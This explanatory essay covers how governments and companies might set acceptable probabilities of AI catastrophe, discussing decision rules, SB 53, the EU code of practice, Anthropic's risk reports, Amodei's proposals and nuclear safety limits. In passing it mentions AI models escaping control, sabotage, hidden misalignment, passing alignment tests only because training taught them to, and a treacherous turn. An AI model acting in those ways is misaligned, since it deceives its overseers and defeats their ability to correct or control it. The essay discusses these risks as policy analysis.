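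The last objection can be answered by counting only the deaths of living people. Cremer and Kemp themselves accept that nearly everyone wants to avoid extinction. A break-even calculation can use a range of probabilities instead of a single estimate, since one can check whether every estimate in the range leads to the same choice. A government that refuses to state a probability still acts as though the risk were above or below the break-even value. Stating a probability would make its guess easier to challenge, though no more accurate.

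Their strongest point is about response risk, their term for the harm that comes from trying to prevent a catastrophe. The United States passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and much of the surveillance it allowed outlasted the emergency. The threat of nuclear war led the country to let the president alone order a nuclear attack. One study they cite found that governments that used more emergency powers after natural disasters had more deaths, even after accounting for the severity of the disaster. Governments could use the threat of extinction to justify almost any measure.

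This should be counted in C, though advocates of drastic measures often leave it out. But Cremer and Kemp also complain that the field rarely asks how to stop dangerous technologies, and want it to take bans and moratoria more seriously. A worldwide ban on advanced AI would need inspectors with considerable powers, so it would carry some of the response risk they warn about. They cite the 1976 treaty against weaponizing the weather as a ban that seems to have worked, but few armies had much use for weather modification, whereas many companies and governments want better AI.

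### Rules that use no probabilities

Under the precautionary principle, people should guard against a serious threat before they have proof of it. A weak version appears in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. It states that "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Few people would object to this, and it permits compulsory testing of AI, but it leaves open how much cost is too much. Much stronger versions require anyone introducing a technology to show first that it is safe, which no company could do for superintelligence today. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the strong principle forbids everything, including precautions, because precautions have dangers too. A halt to AI, for example, might delay a vaccine that would have stopped a deadly pandemic.

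Other rules compare how each option would turn out in several possible worlds. The numbers in this invented example are losses, and 100 is the worst.

| Option | AI is easy to make safe | AI is safe if companies take their time | Nobody can make AI safe for decades | Worst loss | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Race ahead | 0 | 60 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Test and slow down | 5 | 10 | 80 | 80 | 30 |
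| Long halt | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Someone who wants the smallest possible loss in the worst case chooses the halt. Regret is the difference between an option's loss and the smallest loss possible in the same world. For example, racing ahead when companies should have taken their time loses 60 instead of 10, a regret of 50. Someone who wants to keep the largest regret as small as possible chooses to test and slow down. If the other two worlds were equally likely, someone using probabilities would prefer the halt only if the third world had a probability of about 59% or more.

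Analysts who look for robust choices do this on a larger scale. They simulate plans in thousands of possible futures, look for a plan that does acceptably in most of them, and study the futures in which it fails. This can show a government what its plan depends on. But these rules need numbers for the losses, and a vast loss dominates them as well. If the first two options' losses in the table's third world were ten times larger, the halt would have the smallest regret, however improbable that world was. The decision would then depend on whether someone had included that world in the table. Leaving out probabilities therefore doesn't avoid the problem of Pascal's mugging, because somebody still has to judge which worlds are plausible enough to include.

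Building resilience is a more practical way to avoid the argument about p(doom). Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call it the most neglected part of society's defences and announce a new research organisation to work on it. They expect very capable models to remain widely available, so they want a broad range of defences, with aligning AI as only one of them. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, offer a resilience agenda for American critical infrastructure, which they say is adopting AI faster than anyone can guard against the risks. A power company that can run its grid by hand is safer from a rogue AI, and also from criminals, storms and faults in its own software, so this ability may be worth its cost even if p(doom) is zero.

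For the same reason, resilience does little to address the largest risk. Backups help a society that survives a disaster and can repair the damage. They would help against an AI able to defeat humanity only if they delayed it long enough for people to respond. Kapoor and colleagues think the speed of human and organisational change will limit how quickly AI transforms society. This view goes back to Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI to electricity and the internet. If they are right, society will have time to adapt. Kapoor and colleagues plan to look for signs that they are wrong by regularly testing whether AI can do open-ended research. In their first test, expert reviewers rejected the papers AI agents wrote.

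### What laws and companies ask for

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have helped someone make a weapon of mass destruction, escaped its developer's or user's control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. The definition covers harms ranging from 51 serious injuries to human extinction. The law gives no probability at which a risk becomes material, but it requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage such risks. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, predicts that California's choices in applying the law will influence other governments.

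The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to requiring an estimate. Companies that sign it agree to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, including loss of control. They may express the result as a range of percentages and euros or simply as a word such as "moderate". Each company then sets its own risk tiers, mostly according to what a model can do, and explains why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. METR (2025) wrote a sample document for companies that have to meet requirements of this kind, but warned that it does not believe the sample "reduces risks to acceptable levels", so a company can comply with the rules and still be unsafe.

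Before these rules, companies had already written safety policies. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, these rely on capability thresholds, which are points at which a model could do severe harm unless the company adds protection. Companies can then ask whether a model has reached a threshold instead of how likely a catastrophe is, and testers have a better chance of answering the first question. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed twelve such policies against 65 criteria, many of which they adapted from other dangerous industries, because laws increasingly treat the policies as a way to hold companies to account.

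Anthropic's policy goes further and requires regular reports on the overall level of risk, which the company states in words. In February 2026 it rated the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4.6 model "very low but not negligible". In April it rated the risk from a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, as very low but higher than before. By August the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings had risen to "low", according to the security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Readers can tell that Anthropic thinks the risk has increased, but not whether "low" means 0.1% or 5%.

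The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides the argument into claims, much as Carlsmith did, but gives each a phrase instead of a number. Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that a model has severe, undetected misalignment affecting its behaviour in general, and "somewhat likely" that the company would prevent a catastrophe if one did. If "very unlikely" means between 1% and 10%, and "somewhat likely" means between 55% and 80%, the chance that such misalignment exists and the company fails to prevent a catastrophe is between 0.2% and 4.5%. The top of that range is more than 20 times the bottom, and the two could justify very different decisions.

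Outsiders can check the reasoning even without numbers. METR (2026) reviewed part of the February report, which rated the risk of catastrophe from AI that automates research as very low. METR had access to some unpublished material and concluded that the report did not adequately support the rating. This criticism of the argument doesn't mean that the risk is high. The August report gave an example of how such an argument can fail. Anthropic disclosed that one of its filters against chemical and biological misuse had a gap that the company didn't notice for eleven months, and it changed an earlier rating as a result.

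Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks people are too quick to talk about auditing companies' safety claims, because companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and there is no settled method for measuring whether an AI might try to escape control. She adds that good scores on alignment tests may only show that training taught the model to pass the tests.

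### Amodei's proposal

In November 2026 Amodei proposed principles for an American law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects comparing AI to a dice throw with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on what developers and governments do. This is a fair criticism of stating p(doom), the probability of an AI catastrophe, as a single number, because that number combines a forecast about the technology with a forecast about people's choices.

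*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes rules proposed by Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they started training a new frontier model or began to use one internally, and they would have to disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models for risks involving biology, cybersecurity and loss of control. Evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee. The government could block a model that posed an "unacceptable risk to the public". Amodei wants a well-defined process for that decision, so that it isn't arbitrary or secret, but the process would still need a standard for which risks are unacceptable.

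TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that an earlier draft bill from Anthropic, which Politico obtained in October, would allow the government to block models that threaten more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. These thresholds are the same as in SB 53 and measure the harm, not its probability. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June, refers to a "significant risk of catastrophic harm" but doesn't specify a probability either.

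Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that careful work can make the risks very small. The proposal would at least force companies to produce some of the missing argument. Both men also think that lawsuits alone cannot make AI companies careful enough. A company can't pay more in damages than it owns, and nobody would be left to sue it after human extinction.

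### How nuclear regulators use numbers

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has had numerical safety goals since 1986. Under one of them, a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to a neighbour's risk of dying in an accident. The commission put the ordinary risk at about one in 2,000 a year, so the limit on the added risk is about one in two million a year. Its staff also use a benchmark of one accident that seriously damages a reactor's core per 10,000 years of operation.

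| | Harm | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US nuclear safety goal | A neighbour dies soon after an accident | About one in two million a year |
| SB 53 | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage | "Foreseeable and material" |
| EU code of practice | Systemic risks, including loss of control | Acceptable level set by each company |
| Amodei's proposal | Risks from biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and similar threats | "Unacceptable" |

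AI would fail the nuclear goal on almost anyone's estimate. Hubinger's estimate of 10% within a decade is about 1% a year for every person on Earth, or 20,000 times the limit. Even the sceptics' estimate of 0.12% by 2100 is about 30 times the limit, if it means that everyone dies.

This doesn't mean governments should simply apply the nuclear limit to AI. Nuclear regulators can compare their limit with an estimate from probabilistic risk assessment, and accidents give them a rough check on that estimate. Five reactors at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima suffered severe core damage in about 20,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide, or one per 4,000. That rate is higher than the American benchmark, though it includes old and foreign designs. An AI company told to keep the chance of extinction below one in two million could only produce an estimate that nobody could check.

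A limit can still be useful before anyone can measure the risk accurately. Companies would know how strong their evidence has to be, and politicians would have to say openly what chance of catastrophe they are willing to accept. At present, readers have to decide for themselves what chance "low" or "unacceptable" means.

### Does a global halt need stronger evidence?

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) criticised people who had demanded extreme action on AI without the evidence to justify it. By September he wanted companies to slow down, but in November he still called a pause infeasible and undesirable. He thinks that authoritarian states might build AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that it can be built safely.

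The break-even formula supports part of this view, because a measure that costs more has to prevent more harm. But the p(doom) needed to justify it may still be far from certainty, and it depends heavily on the other two inputs.

| A halt that costs | And removes | Is worth it if p(doom) is above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 million lives | Half of the risk | 0.5% |
| 20 million lives | A twentieth of the risk | 5% |
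| 200 million lives | A twentieth of the risk | 50% |

A halt might remove only a twentieth of the risk if some countries ignored it or laboratories kept working in secret. Much of the argument over a halt should therefore be about whether governments could enforce it and what people would lose. Both questions would remain even if someone proved that superintelligence would be deadly. A halt could still be justified if p(doom) were below 50%.

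Stronger evidence is different from a higher probability. Two governments might both put the risk at 5%, one after years of research and the other after an afternoon's discussion. If they must make a final decision today, the formula gives them the same answer. If they can wait, the second government has more to gain from learning more, as long as the danger doesn't arrive in the meantime. The value of learning more often favours small, reversible steps. Amodei gives a similar reason for why he was wary of detailed laws in 2023 and 2024, when nobody knew what form the risks would take.

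A halt has the advantage that governments can lift it, whereas extinction is permanent. But a halt would also do some permanent harm. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and a long halt would cause many such deaths if AI can speed up medicine as much as Amodei expects. Carrying on, however, exposes eight billion people to a risk that most of them never accepted. If advocates of a halt need good evidence that it would do more good than harm, companies need equally good evidence for carrying on.

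Some less drastic measures reduce the risk a little and also produce evidence. Anthropic now waits 14 days after training a model before letting it do research that would improve future models, and it has delayed training its next model from November to January to work on security and alignment. Governments could prepare for a halt by agreeing how to inspect data centres and which test results would trigger one. Preparation is far less disruptive than a halt, so it is worthwhile at a much lower p(doom). But it helps only if there is some warning before the danger arrives, which a treacherous turn would not give.
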